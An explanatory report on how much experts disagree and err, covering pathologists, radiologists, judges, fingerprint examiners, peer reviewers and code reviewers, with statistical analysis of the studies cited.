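These sixteen pathologists may differ less in skill than that range suggests, because with 500 cases each, equally good readers could get rates several points apart by chance. The teams of adjudicators who compared the diagnoses also judged them differently, finding major disagreements in anywhere from 1.7 to 21.1 percent of the microscope readings they checked. The rate was higher when the original report was long (9.60 percent) than when it was short (5.48 percent). Wharton and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of comparing a long report with a reader's brief one, although long reports probably also describe more complicated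 cases. The study left out readings on which a pathologist needed more information or a specialist's help, and this exclusion would have lowered the rate.

### Suspected melanomas

*Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging* describes the design of M-Path, a similar study by Elmore's group on pigmented skin lesions. Pathologists from ten states each read 48 biopsies from a pool of 240, then read the same slides again at least eight months later, so the researchers could separate each pathologist's inconsistency from disagreement between pathologists. The pathologists chose from more than 50 diagnostic terms, which the group's scheme sorts into five classes from benign to clearly invasive melanoma. Pathologists are most likely to reproduce a diagnosis at the two ends of that scale, according to *Molecular Biomarkers for Melanoma Screening, Diagnosis and Prognosis*. Disagreement on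 breast biopsies is also greatest in the middle of the diagnostic range.

A German study avoided the problem of hand-picked cases by collecting 792 suspicious lesions as they came in at eight university hospitals (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025, *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*). Eight experts with a median of 34 years' experience classified each lesion as invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma, an ordinary mole or something else. All eight agreed on 53.5 percent of the lesions, and at least five agreed on 90.9 percent. They agreed least on non-invasive melanoma, where they were unanimous in only 10 of 73 cases.

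The counting argument from the first section gives a minimum error rate for these experts too. Even if the most common answer was right every time, at least 819 of their 6,336 answers, or 13 percent, were wrong. This rate is an average over consecutive cases, which nobody had picked for their difficulty, although a doctor had already found each lesion suspicious enough to remove.

The experts seem to have drawn the line between categories in different places. One diagnosed invasive melanoma in 18.8 percent of the lesions and another in 28.9 percent of the same lesions, a difference of about 80 patients. Pathologists differ similarly when they grade DCIS by how abnormal the cells look. In *Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ*, nine breast pathologists graded the same slides, and some tended to give higher grades than others. *Significant inter- and intra-laboratory variation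 in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ* found the same pattern in routine Dutch reports, where 14 of 46 pathologists departed significantly from the national proportions for the two higher grades. Some of those departures may have been justified because the Dutch pathologists saw different patients, but that can't explain the differences among the nine who graded the same slides. This is level noise, and agreeing on a common threshold might remove much of it.

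Haggenmüller and colleagues' panel disagreed with the local pathologist's diagnosis on 14.9 percent of the lesions. The rate was 5.7 percent at one hospital and between 17.5 and 19.3 percent at the other five with enough cases to compare. The hospital with the lowest rate required two pathologists to agree on every melanoma, routinely used extra stains, and often examined unclear lesions with a special microscope before surgery. These practices seem likely to explain at least part of the difference, though the hospital may also have had better pathologists or easier cases.

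### Mammograms

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer look for signs that a woman needs further tests. Keen and Keen (2008), in *How does age affect baseline screening mammography performance measures?*, cite figures on how much these radiologists' performance varies, using data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, which follows up screened women in the United States.

| Position among radiologists | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
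|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile (weak) | 67.5% | 17.3% |
| Median | 81.3% | 10.6% |
| 90th percentile (strong) | 89.3% | 5.1% |

Nine in ten radiologists would meet a minimum sensitivity of 67.5 percent, half would meet 81.3 percent, and one in ten would meet 89.3 percent. The same shares would meet maximum false-positive rates of 17.3, 10.6 and 5.1 percent, respectively. Among 1,000 women without cancer, a radiologist with the highest of these rates would call back 173, and one with the lowest would call back 51.

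A sensible employer would require radiologists to meet the median on both cancer detection and false positives, and fewer would pass than if only one were required. Half the radiologists meet the median on each measure, so a quarter would meet both if the two were unrelated. But Keen and Keen note that radiologists with many false positives also tend to catch more cancers, so the true share is probably below a quarter.

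The sensitivity figures are less certain than the false-positive rates. A radiologist who reads first mammograms for 1,000 women aged 50 sees only about eight cancers, so one more miss lowers her sensitivity by more than 12 points. Some of the radiologists with the lowest sensitivity were probably unlucky. The data are also old, and the radiologists read different women's mammograms.

Test sets avoid the last two problems but again raise the question of hard cases. Lewis, Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, gave 30 mammograms to 35 readers, six of them trainees. Senior radiologists picked the cases to show calcium deposits, which can be harmless or a sign of cancer. Average sensitivity was 63 percent and specificity 68 percent, both far below the medians from practice.

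More than half of the readers were wrong on four of the ten cancers, so a majority vote of all 35 would have missed them. An AI model flagged three of those four, but the researchers had chosen its threshold on the same 30 cases, so its results look better than they would on new ones.

Test sets can also change how readers behave. Fewer than 1 in 100 women screened have cancer, compared with a third of the cases in a typical test set. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* (Trieu, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that a high share of cancers makes readers more willing to flag a case. This raises their sensitivity and lowers their specificity, even if their skill is the same.

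In Trieu and colleagues' experiment, 25 Vietnamese radiologists read a set of 60 mammograms, saw which cancers they had missed, and then read a second set. In relative terms, their sensitivity rose by 11.4 percent, but their specificity fell by 18.5 percent and the area under the ROC curve fell by 5.4 percent. Trieu and colleagues attribute the fall in specificity mainly to the large number of cancers, but that explanation is weak because the first set had more cancers (22, against 20 in the second). The feedback on missed cancers may have made the radiologists more cautious, and the second set was also harder. The radiologists also got better at locating cancers on the image, so the training may have improved their skill as well as lowering their threshold for reporting cancer.

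### Pneumonia on chest X-rays

Records from ordinary practice avoid the artificial conditions of a test, but a radiologist who finds more disease may simply have sicker patients. To address this, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. There, the choice of radiologist depends largely on who is available when the patient arrives, so assignment is close to random among patients who come to the same hospital at similar times. The researchers checked this and found that patient characteristics that strongly predict a missed pneumonia barely predicted which radiologist a patient got.

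The dataset contains 5.5 million X-rays, according to the 2021 version of the working paper, and more than 4 million potential cases of pneumonia, according to Stanford FSI's *Missed diagnoses*, an account of the published article.

Chan and colleagues calculated each radiologist's diagnosis rate, the share of patients diagnosed with pneumonia, and miss rate, the share who went home without that diagnosis but returned with it within ten days. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9 to 12.3 percent. Moving a patient between the same percentiles of miss rates would raise the chance of a missed pneumonia from 0.2 to 1.8 percent.

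Differences in threshold alone cannot explain these numbers, as three invented radiologists show. Each sees 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia.

| | Diagnosed correctly | Diagnosed wrongly | Total diagnosed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and strict | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Skilled and lenient | 95 | 30 | 125 | 5 |
| Less skilled | 80 | 45 | 125 | 20 |

Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia at higher rates also had higher miss rates, like the radiologists in the first and third rows. They therefore can't all lie on the same ROC curve, because if they differed only in threshold, like those in the first two rows, the ones who diagnosed more pneumonia would miss less of it. Even among radiologists with the same diagnosis rate, miss rates at the 90th percentile were 0.7 percentage points higher than at the 10th.

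The researchers could not see the wrong diagnoses directly, because a patient who takes antibiotics and recovers may or may not have had pneumonia. But the numbers in each row obey a simple rule:

wrong diagnoses = total diagnosed + missed − patients with pneumonia

Because patients are assigned to radiologists almost at random, about the same share of each radiologist's patients have the disease. A radiologist who diagnoses more patients with it and also misses more cases must therefore be diagnosing more patients who don't have it.

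To explain why less skilled radiologists diagnose more, Chan and colleagues built a model in which each radiologist forms an impression of how likely pneumonia is and diagnoses it when that likelihood exceeds some threshold. They estimate that radiologists, on average, treat a missed pneumonia as 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. A radiologist who knows her impressions are unreliable therefore has good reason to diagnose more patients. She will still miss more cases than a skilled colleague, because some of her sick patients look healthy to her.

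In the model, skill is the correlation between a radiologist's impression and the patient's true condition. The average is 0.85, with 0.76 at the 10th percentile and 0.93 at the 90th. Squaring these correlations shows that a radiologist's impressions account for about 58 percent of the variation in patients' conditions at the 10th percentile and 86 percent at the 90th.

In both the working paper and the published version, Chan and colleagues estimate that differences in skill explain 39 percent of the variation in diagnostic decisions. In the working paper, they also attribute 78 percent of the variation in outcomes to skill. In the published abstract, they more cautiously describe skill and preferences as only "partially identified", meaning that the data narrow the range of possible values but don't determine a single one. The finding that radiologists who diagnose more cases also tend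 to miss more is therefore stronger evidence than the exact percentages, which depend on the model.

This result changes how an employer should respond to disagreement. Two equally skilled readers with different thresholds, like the pathologists in the previous section, need only a common instruction to resolve their disagreement. But ordering all radiologists to diagnose pneumonia at the same rate could make patients worse off, because less skilled radiologists would have to stop compensating for their uncertainty. Chan and colleagues estimate that improving skill would do much more good.

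*Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound*, a small study, found a similar pattern in how well six examiners told malignant tumours of a salivary gland from benign ones. It measured this with d′, the distance between a reader's average suspicion of malignant cases and of benign cases, in standard deviations. The scores ran from 0.83 to 2.52, which correspond to areas under the ROC curve of 0.72 and 0.96 under the usual bell-curve assumptions. The two weakest examiners were the only two who leaned towards calling a tumour malignant, though with six people this could be a coincidence. In mammography, by contrast, readers who raise more false alarms tend to catch more cancers, so differences in threshold may matter more there.

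Chan and colleagues also found higher skill among older radiologists and among those who read more chest X-rays. Neither link shows that practice builds skill, because hospitals may give better radiologists more work and weaker ones may leave the job earlier. The more skilled radiologists wrote shorter reports but spent more time on them. Some of what the model measures as skill may therefore be effort, which could fall under a heavier workload.

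## How often judges and peer reviewers disagree

Most studies of judges and peer reviewers measure disagreement, because researchers usually have no correct answer to compare the decisions with. Researchers can check a pathologist against a consensus diagnosis, and a radiologist against what later happened to the patient. But no test can show that a prison sentence was two years too long, and a rejected grant application seldom leads to research that could prove the reviewers wrong. People dispute how much of the disagreement is error.

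### Sentences for identical files

Partridge and Eldridge (1974), in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, gave 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont files on the same 20 defendants. In an extortion case, the sentences ran from three years in prison with no fine to 20 years and a fine of $65,000. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether to imprison the defendant.

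Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, put 16 short hypothetical cases to 208 federal judges. The average sentence was 7.0 years, and two judges chosen at random differed on the same case by an average of 3.8 years. Because every judge sentenced the same offenders, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein could later divide the noise, in years:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² = 2.4² + 2.4² ≈ 3.4²

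Pattern noise here includes occasion noise, since each judge saw each case only once. If all the judges had been equally severe on average, system noise would have fallen only from 3.4 to 2.4 years, because they also disagreed about which offenders deserved longer sentences.

Both studies predate the federal sentencing guidelines, which took effect in 1987, and a judge who reads a summary doesn't see the defendant. The studies are therefore better evidence that trained judges can differ widely on the same facts than of how much sentences vary in court today.

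### Asylum decisions in one building

Asylum records cover real decisions, but no two judges decide the same case. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) therefore compared judges in the same court who heard applicants from the same country. In Miami, one immigration judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 percent.

If the two judges had similar applicants, and each case has one legally correct outcome, their error rates must add up to at least 83 percentage points. For example, if 40 percent of the applicants qualified for asylum, the strict judge wrongly refused at least 35 percent of her applicants, and the lenient one wrongly accepted at least 48 percent of his. No other share gives a lower minimum total. The calculation doesn't show which judge was closer to the truth, and this is hard to check because the court rarely learns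 what happened to the people it sent back.

That pair is an extreme choice from a large court, and their applicants may have differed in ways the records don't show. The US Government Accountability Office (2016), in *Asylum*, adjusted for several characteristics of applicants and judges in decisions from 2008 to 2014. It estimated that a typical applicant's chance of asylum still varied between judges by 47 percentage points for those who had come forward voluntarily, and by 57 points for those who had claimed asylum as a defence against deportation. These figures are old, and they compare judges across the country, so some of the variation may come from regional differences.

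### Bail decisions with partly known outcomes

Researchers can partly check bail decisions against outcomes. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied New York City, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial in jail. Under state law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. Court records show whether released defendants came back, but nobody can know whether the jailed ones would have.

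The researchers worked around this gap by starting with the most lenient judges, who had released the most people and so left the fewest outcomes unknown. They trained an algorithm to predict who would miss court, then used it to choose additional defendants to jail from among those the lenient judges had released, until the release rate matched that of stricter judges. Cases reach the judges in a courthouse almost at random, so the stricter judges' defendants were a fair comparison. At the same release rate, the algorithm's choices led to fewer missed court dates than the stricter judges' choices.

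Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that their algorithm could have cut missed court appearances by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people. Judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants it ranked in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56.3 percent of those released failed to appear.

Differences in values cannot easily explain this. A judge who merely cared more about missed court dates would jail the next riskiest defendants, but the stricter judges jailed additional people from across the range of predicted risk. Similarly, Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also missed more of it. But some judges may have considered things the law left out, such as a defendant's job or children, so some of the apparent mistakes may have been deliberate.

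### Fingerprint examiners

Fingerprint examiners also work in the legal system, but the questions they judge have a correct answer. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) tested 169 examiners on about 100 pairs of prints each. The researchers knew whether each pair came from the same person. Examiners could declare a match, rule one out or call the comparison inconclusive.

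Five examiners made a total of six false matches, or 0.1 percent of comparisons between different people's prints. Examiners missed matches in 7.5 percent of comparisons between prints from the same person, and 85 percent of examiners missed at least one.

The examiners made an average of about 35 comparisons in which they could have missed a match. If all of them had the same 7.5 percent error rate, about 94 percent would have missed at least one. In fact 85 percent did, which suggests that the errors were concentrated among somewhat fewer examiners than chance alone would produce. An examiner can also avoid errors by answering "inconclusive" more often, so a record without errors may reflect caution as well as skill.

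Each of the 164 examiners with no false matches had only about 24 chances to make one, so a clean record doesn't establish that an examiner is reliable. An examiner with a false-match rate of 5 percent, which would be alarming in criminal cases, would have a 29 percent chance of a clean record on a test of that length. The low overall false-match rate is better evidence that most of them are careful about declaring a match. A second, independent examiner would have caught all six false matches, because no two examiners made the same one.

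### Two committees at one conference

Peer reviewers rarely judge work that has a definite answer, but conference organisers can test whether reviewers agree by having two groups review the same papers. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, did this in 2014 and 2021. Each time, the organisers chose about 10 percent of submissions at random and sent each one to two separate committees.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second experiment. Each copy of a paper had its own reviewers and its own area chair, who leads the discussion and recommends a decision. The committees did not know that a second copy existed, but the submitting authors did and were told to answer each set of reviews independently.

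| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee did not accept | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

If two committees each accepted a share *a* of papers at random, they would disagree on 2 × a × (1 − a) of them. At the 2021 experiment's acceptance rate of 22.7 percent, that is 35.1 percent of papers. The actual committees disagreed about a third less often, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.34. If the conference had repeated the review with a different committee, about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed.

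The 2021 figure includes 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, and these could not produce a disagreement. Huang (2026) points out in *The Review Lottery* that the rate is 26.6 percent without them. In 50 cases, authors commented only on the copy with the higher scores, which may have pushed the two committees further apart and raised the rate.

The committees disagreed most about which papers were the best. One chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that accepting fewer papers would make the conference's decisions more arbitrary, while accepting somewhat more would leave them about as arbitrary as they are now.

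Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, used the scores from 2014 to estimate how much of the variation was subjective. They divided each score into a part shared by all the paper's reviewers, the reviewer's general leniency, and a remainder specific to that reviewer and that paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Because the shared part and the remainder vary almost equally, they attribute 50 percent of the variation left after correcting for leniency to subjective opinion.

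That share may be too low. If half the variation in a single score were shared, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts that the average scores of two three-person committees would correlate at 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065, which implies that only about 29 percent of the variation in a single score was common to both committees. Huang makes a similar calculation for 2021 and gets 26 to 32 percent, depending on the number of reviewers. One possible reason for the gap is that reviewers on the same committee influence one another, which makes their scores converge. A model fitted to only one committee per paper would attribute that convergence to the paper's quality.

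No conference seems to have repeated the full experiment since 2021. Huang estimated what would happen at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, using 134,912 public review scores from 2017 to 2025. A statistical model separated paper quality from reviewer noise, and a simulation then drew two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20 to 25 percent of papers, with no reliable trend over the nine years. When Huang checked the method against the 2021 experiment, it predicted 21.9 percent disagreement, but the actual figure was 26.6 percent, so the ICLR estimates are probably somewhat low. The study is a preprint by an independent researcher, and its simulation can't replace a real second committee.

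### Grants and journals

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health and found no agreement among 43 reviewers on the quality of 25 applications, in either the scores or the written critiques. According to Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer scored consistently, but reviewers differed in how many points they took off for the same number of weaknesses. A common scoring rule might therefore reduce disagreement over scores, though it would not help where reviewers saw different weaknesses. The applications may also have been too similar in quality for any reliability coefficient to be high.

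The same research group also measured how discussion affects agreement. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.08 for individual reviewers before their panels met. After discussion, alpha was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels, so one panel's consensus did not predict another's. The same problem could affect any field that uses a panel's consensus as its reference standard.

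Larger datasets show more agreement than this, but still not much. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average ICC of 0.34 and an average kappa of 0.17. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed grant reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that the ICC for one reviewer ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. The funders used three to five reviewers per application, but would have needed between 8 and 14 to reach an average-rater ICC of 0.75.

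Some studies have found that reviewers agree fairly well. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* studied a German journal whose reviewers usually recommended revision. When one answer dominates, Cohen's kappa can be low even when reviewers mostly agree (see the section on measures). With an alternative kappa, the reviewers agreed substantially about acceptance, though still not about rejection. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, report good agreement on 24,897 applications for European research grants. Reviewers' scores for an application typically differed from their average by 5.4 points out of 100.

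Reviewers can give an application similar scores and still be unable to tell it apart from others. Of the four Norwegian funders, the Foundation Dam had the smallest average deviation, 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, but also the lowest intraclass correlation (ICC). Its scores were so close together that even half a point could change an application's rank. A funder that must choose the best tenth of its applications therefore needs to know the ICC.

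Judges and reviewers usually agree more about bad work than about good work. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* compared pairs of reviewers on whether an application deserved funding. They agreed on 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications but on only 33 to 35 percent of the top ones, and greater expertise made no difference. Chance explains some of this gap, because two reviewers who each approve few applications will reject mostly the same ones even if they choose at random. A funder could reasonably trust one reviewer to reject a hopeless application but not to choose among the best ones.

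Results also depend on who does the reviewing. Social Science Space's *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?* (2025) describes an experiment in which the Volkswagen Foundation had both a traditional panel and the applicants judge the same proposals. The two methods chose only some of the same projects. Stafford, in *Distributed Peer Review*, adds that even a second round of review by the applicants would be very unlikely to pick the same winners. Two Dutch panels that saw the same proposals also differed, though they agreed more often than chance.

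### Do a few unreliable reviewers cause the disagreement?

Hesselberg and colleagues tested whether some reviewers' scores were consistently further than others' from the average score for the same application. Stable differences between reviewers explained only 3.1 percent of the variation in this distance. The average distance was 0.57 points, and the model implies that about two thirds of reviewers had personal averages between 0.48 and 0.66. Correcting every reviewer's general leniency or severity would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5 percent.

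A funder therefore could not solve the problem by dismissing its harshest or most erratic reviewers. The reviewers may still have differed in quality, because one who correctly sees a flaw that colleagues miss deviates from the average as much as one who imagines one.

Specialists disagreed about 15 percent more than general panel members, although the researchers had expected them to agree more because they know the subject better. Specialists may notice debatable points that others overlook, or they may receive the most difficult applications. In-depth reviews had about 6 percent less disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues infer that time and effort increase agreement more than expertise does. This is plausible, but the funders did not assign reviewers at random.

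### Error or legitimate difference

Much of this evidence can be interpreted in two ways. The first is that a paper either merits acceptance or doesn't, so one committee is wrong whenever two disagree. The 2021 NeurIPS committees would then have made at least 203 errors in 1,764 decisions, or 11.5 percent. The second is that both committees may be right by their own standards. One reviewer cares most about originality and another about rigour, and a judge who wants to deter crime will choose a different sentence from one who wants to rehabilitate the offender.

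Cortes and Lawrence argue that some variation between committees protects unusual work, because no single mistaken preference can exclude it everywhere. They also point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. Hesselberg and colleagues accept that diverse views are useful, but they compare peer review to a thermometer. If two readings taken moments apart differ by 3 °C, nobody can rely on them, however good the reason for the difference. An applicant who loses funding because of the choice of reviewer has a fair complaint on either view.

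The area chairs' comments on the 2021 experiment suggest that both explanations are partly right. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the chairs the other committee's reviews and received feedback on 99 of the 203 disputed papers. The chair called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement in 48 percent of the responses, stood by the original decision in 45 percent, and thought the other committee had been right in only 7 percent. Some disagreements were about how much a contribution was worth. Others arose because one committee had overlooked an incorrect proof, a flawed method or close earlier work that the other had found.

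If disagreement is error, a pool of reliable experts exists in principle, and an employer can look for it with gold items. If disagreement reflects legitimate differences in values, accuracy has no meaning until someone decides which values apply. The employer would first have to write a policy, such as how much weight to give originality, and then test who applies it correctly. The size of the reliable pool would depend on that policy. Without a policy, people score well on an answer key merely by sharing its author's preferences. The same problem arises when psychiatrists with different clinical approaches grade AI output.

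Many judgments can be split into questions that have a true answer, such as whether a proof is correct or whether a defendant returned to court, and questions that don't, such as how important the theorem is or how many missed court dates justify jailing one more person. A journal could plant errors in papers and count how many reviewers find them, while leaving the question of importance to its editors.

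### What repeats and outcomes can settle

Disguised repeats can show how much disagreement comes from passing lapses. Suppose the 208 judges had sentenced the same offenders again months later, without recognising the files. A judge's sentences on the two occasions would differ according to this rule:

variance of the change = 2 × occasion noise²

If the changes had a standard deviation of 2 years, occasion noise would be 2/√2, or about 1.4 years. Removing it from the 2.4 years of pattern noise would leave √(2.4² − 1.4²), or about 1.9 years, of lasting differences. A coherent set of values can explain only these lasting differences, not why a judge would grant parole in the morning and refuse it in an identical case that afternoon.

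The NeurIPS and Norwegian data contain no such repeats, so they can't separate occasion noise from lasting opinions. *Repeatability and reproducibility of decisions by latent fingerprint examiners* (2012) retested 72 of the fingerprint examiners on some of the same prints after about seven months. The examiners repeated none of their four earlier false matches and 30 percent of their missed matches. Most of the errors therefore didn't recur, but 30 percent is four times the overall error rate, so some prints, or some examiners' way of reading them, led to errors both times.

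A lasting difference between two experts may come from a mistake or from different values, and only outcomes can distinguish the two, as with the radiologists. If one bail judge jails more people than another and still has as many missed court dates, different values are a poor explanation.

Judgments are harder to check against outcomes in science, because reviewers decide which work gets the chance to succeed. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed 102,740 funded grants and found that review scores did little to separate more productive grants from less productive ones. But all these grants had scored in the best 20 percent, and the study could not show how the rejected applications would have done.

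Cortes and Lawrence partly avoided this problem by tracing 680 rejected papers from 2014, most of which had appeared elsewhere. Review scores had almost no correlation with later citations among accepted papers (0.05) and a weak but real correlation among rejected ones (0.22). Citations measure influence rather than correctness, and acceptance by a famous conference may itself attract them. Still, the result fits the pattern of agreement, in which reviewers are better at recognising weak work than at ranking strong work. Reviewers also make large mistakes about individual papers. The most cited rejected paper now has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

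## How many defects individual code reviewers find

In code review, programmers read a colleague's changes to a program before the changes go into use. Code review is a good test of expert judgment because researchers can plant defects and count how many each reviewer finds. The correct answer doesn't depend on a panel's opinion, as it does for many biopsies, or on values, as it does for prison sentences.

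Planted defects measure sensitivity better than specificity. If a reviewer flags a line that the researchers thought was fine, the reviewer may be wrong or may have found a real defect that the researchers missed. Faulty tests cause a similar problem in coding benchmarks, which the next section covers. Most experiments use short programs that the reviewers have never seen, so detection rates may differ for code they know well.

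### Security flaws and the effect of a warning

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them software professionals, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. The code failed to check what users typed in, and each participant saw one of two versions of this flaw. One allowed SQL injection, a standard example in security textbooks, in which an attacker types in database commands and the program runs them. In the other, a user could gain an unfair benefit by entering a negative amount.

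Participants did not know at first that the study was about security. After the review, the researchers told them that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming its type, and let those who had missed it look again.

| | SQL injection | Missing quantity check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
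| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

The warning helped nearly half of those who had missed the SQL injection, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the quantity check. Several participants said they had first checked whether the code worked, not whether it was safe. A reminder is enough for those reviewers, but it can't help someone who doesn't know what the flaw looks like. Eight people who missed the quantity check thought another planted bug was the vulnerability.

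The warning would probably help less at work, where an employer can rarely promise that the code has a flaw. Everyone who had missed the flaw also looked at the code again when they got the warning, and some might have found it just by looking twice.

For *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 150 reviewers to different instructions. Some received no special instructions, while others were asked to focus on security. The code contained an error message that revealed sensitive information and a cryptographic method known to be risky. According to the paper, asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect vulnerabilities. Adding a checklist brought no significant further gain, even when it was tailored to the flaws in the code.

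The eightfold figure may be an odds ratio, which would exaggerate the difference between the two detection rates. The 2021 paper describes SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found than the missing quantity check, but that is also an odds ratio. The detection rates were 65 percent and 21 percent, a ratio of only about three. Even so, the instructions clearly matter. An employer who tests reviewers by asking them to find the security flaws will overestimate how many they would notice in an ordinary review.

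### File order and working memory

Review tools usually list the changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) collected 219,476 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) and found that files further down the list received fewer comments. To check whether reviewers also miss more defects in those files, the researchers gave 106 people five files to review, with one planted bug in the first file and another in the last, and swapped those two files for about half the participants.

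One bug denied some customers a discount they were entitled to. Of the reviewers who had it in the first file, 34 of 56 (61 percent) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36 percent) of those who had it in the last. The other bug charged the wrong shipping cost to customers in the UK. Reviewers found it 52 percent of the time in the first file and 43 percent in the last, a difference that could easily be chance. On average, reviewers had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. About three quarters of reviewers did not think that a bug's position had affected whether they found it.

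A reviewer who got the discount bug last could therefore look much worse than an equally good colleague who got it first. A fair test should show everyone the files in the same order, or vary the order over many defects.

Reviewers may pay less attention as they go on or run short of working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind during a task. Fregnan and colleagues cite an experiment by Baum and colleagues that linked working memory to finding defects that involve several parts of the code, but only weakly to finding other kinds. A test made up of one-line bugs could therefore fail to measure an ability that matters for reviewing larger changes.

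### Separating skill from luck

The detection rates above are averages over many people. To show that some reviewers are better than others, an experiment must give each person several defects to find, and Fregnan and colleagues' experiment had only two.

| Bugs found | Reviewers | Expected if all were equally good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 28.5 |
| One | 50 | 52.9 |
| Both | 26 | 24.5 |

The right-hand column assumes that everyone had the same 49 percent chance of finding the discount bug and the same 47 percent chance of finding the shipping bug. Luck alone would have produced almost the same split as the actual one, in which 26 people found both bugs and 30 found neither.

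But two bugs are too few to rule out real differences in skill. Suppose each reviewer has a personal detection rate that applies to both bugs. Then:

share who find both = (average rate)² + variance of the personal rates

The results from 106 reviewers are compatible with all reviewers finding defects at the same rate, and also with individual rates that have a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points.

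An earlier experiment, which Braz and colleagues cite as evidence that manual security review is not very effective, gave each reviewer more defects to find. The researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. This could happen even if the developers typically found most of the vulnerabilities. If each developer had a 60 percent chance of finding each one, there would be a 43 percent chance that none of the 30 would find them all.

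Seven defects are also too few to rank people reliably. A developer who finds half of such vulnerabilities on average would find two or fewer of the seven in 23 percent of tests and five or more in another 23 percent.

Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. They may therefore have differed partly in how readily they reported a problem, and ranking them only by how many real vulnerabilities they found would favour whoever reported the most. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. How often someone reviews code is not a consistent guide either, since frequent reviewers did better in Braz and colleagues' 2021 experiment but worse on Fregnan and colleagues' shipping bug.

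### Reviewing with AI help

For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted 48 issues in 12 small programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. Some of the issues were logic bugs, but most, such as duplicated code, made the programs harder to maintain. The developers did a third of the reviews without help, started another third from a review by GPT-4, and started the rest from a complete list of the planted issues, which they believed an AI had produced.

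The median review found 50 percent of the planted issues, with or without GPT-4's help. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42 percent on average, so the developers seem to have added little to them. The developers kept 89 percent of the issues GPT-4 raised, and its help did not save them time.

AI help also made the reviews more alike. Developers working alone commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those who started from GPT-4's reviews and 407 for those who had the complete list of planted issues. Newer models are much stronger than GPT-4, so the 42 percent is out of date. But AI help may well still narrow what reviewers pay attention to, because this happened even with the complete list. Developers with that list usually reported everything on it, but it contained no false issues, so this doesn't prove that they checked it carefully.

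Tufano and colleagues show the spread between reviews only as box plots, without giving individual reviewers' results. The developers also reviewed different programs, so the plots combine differences in the reviewers' skill and the programs' difficulty.

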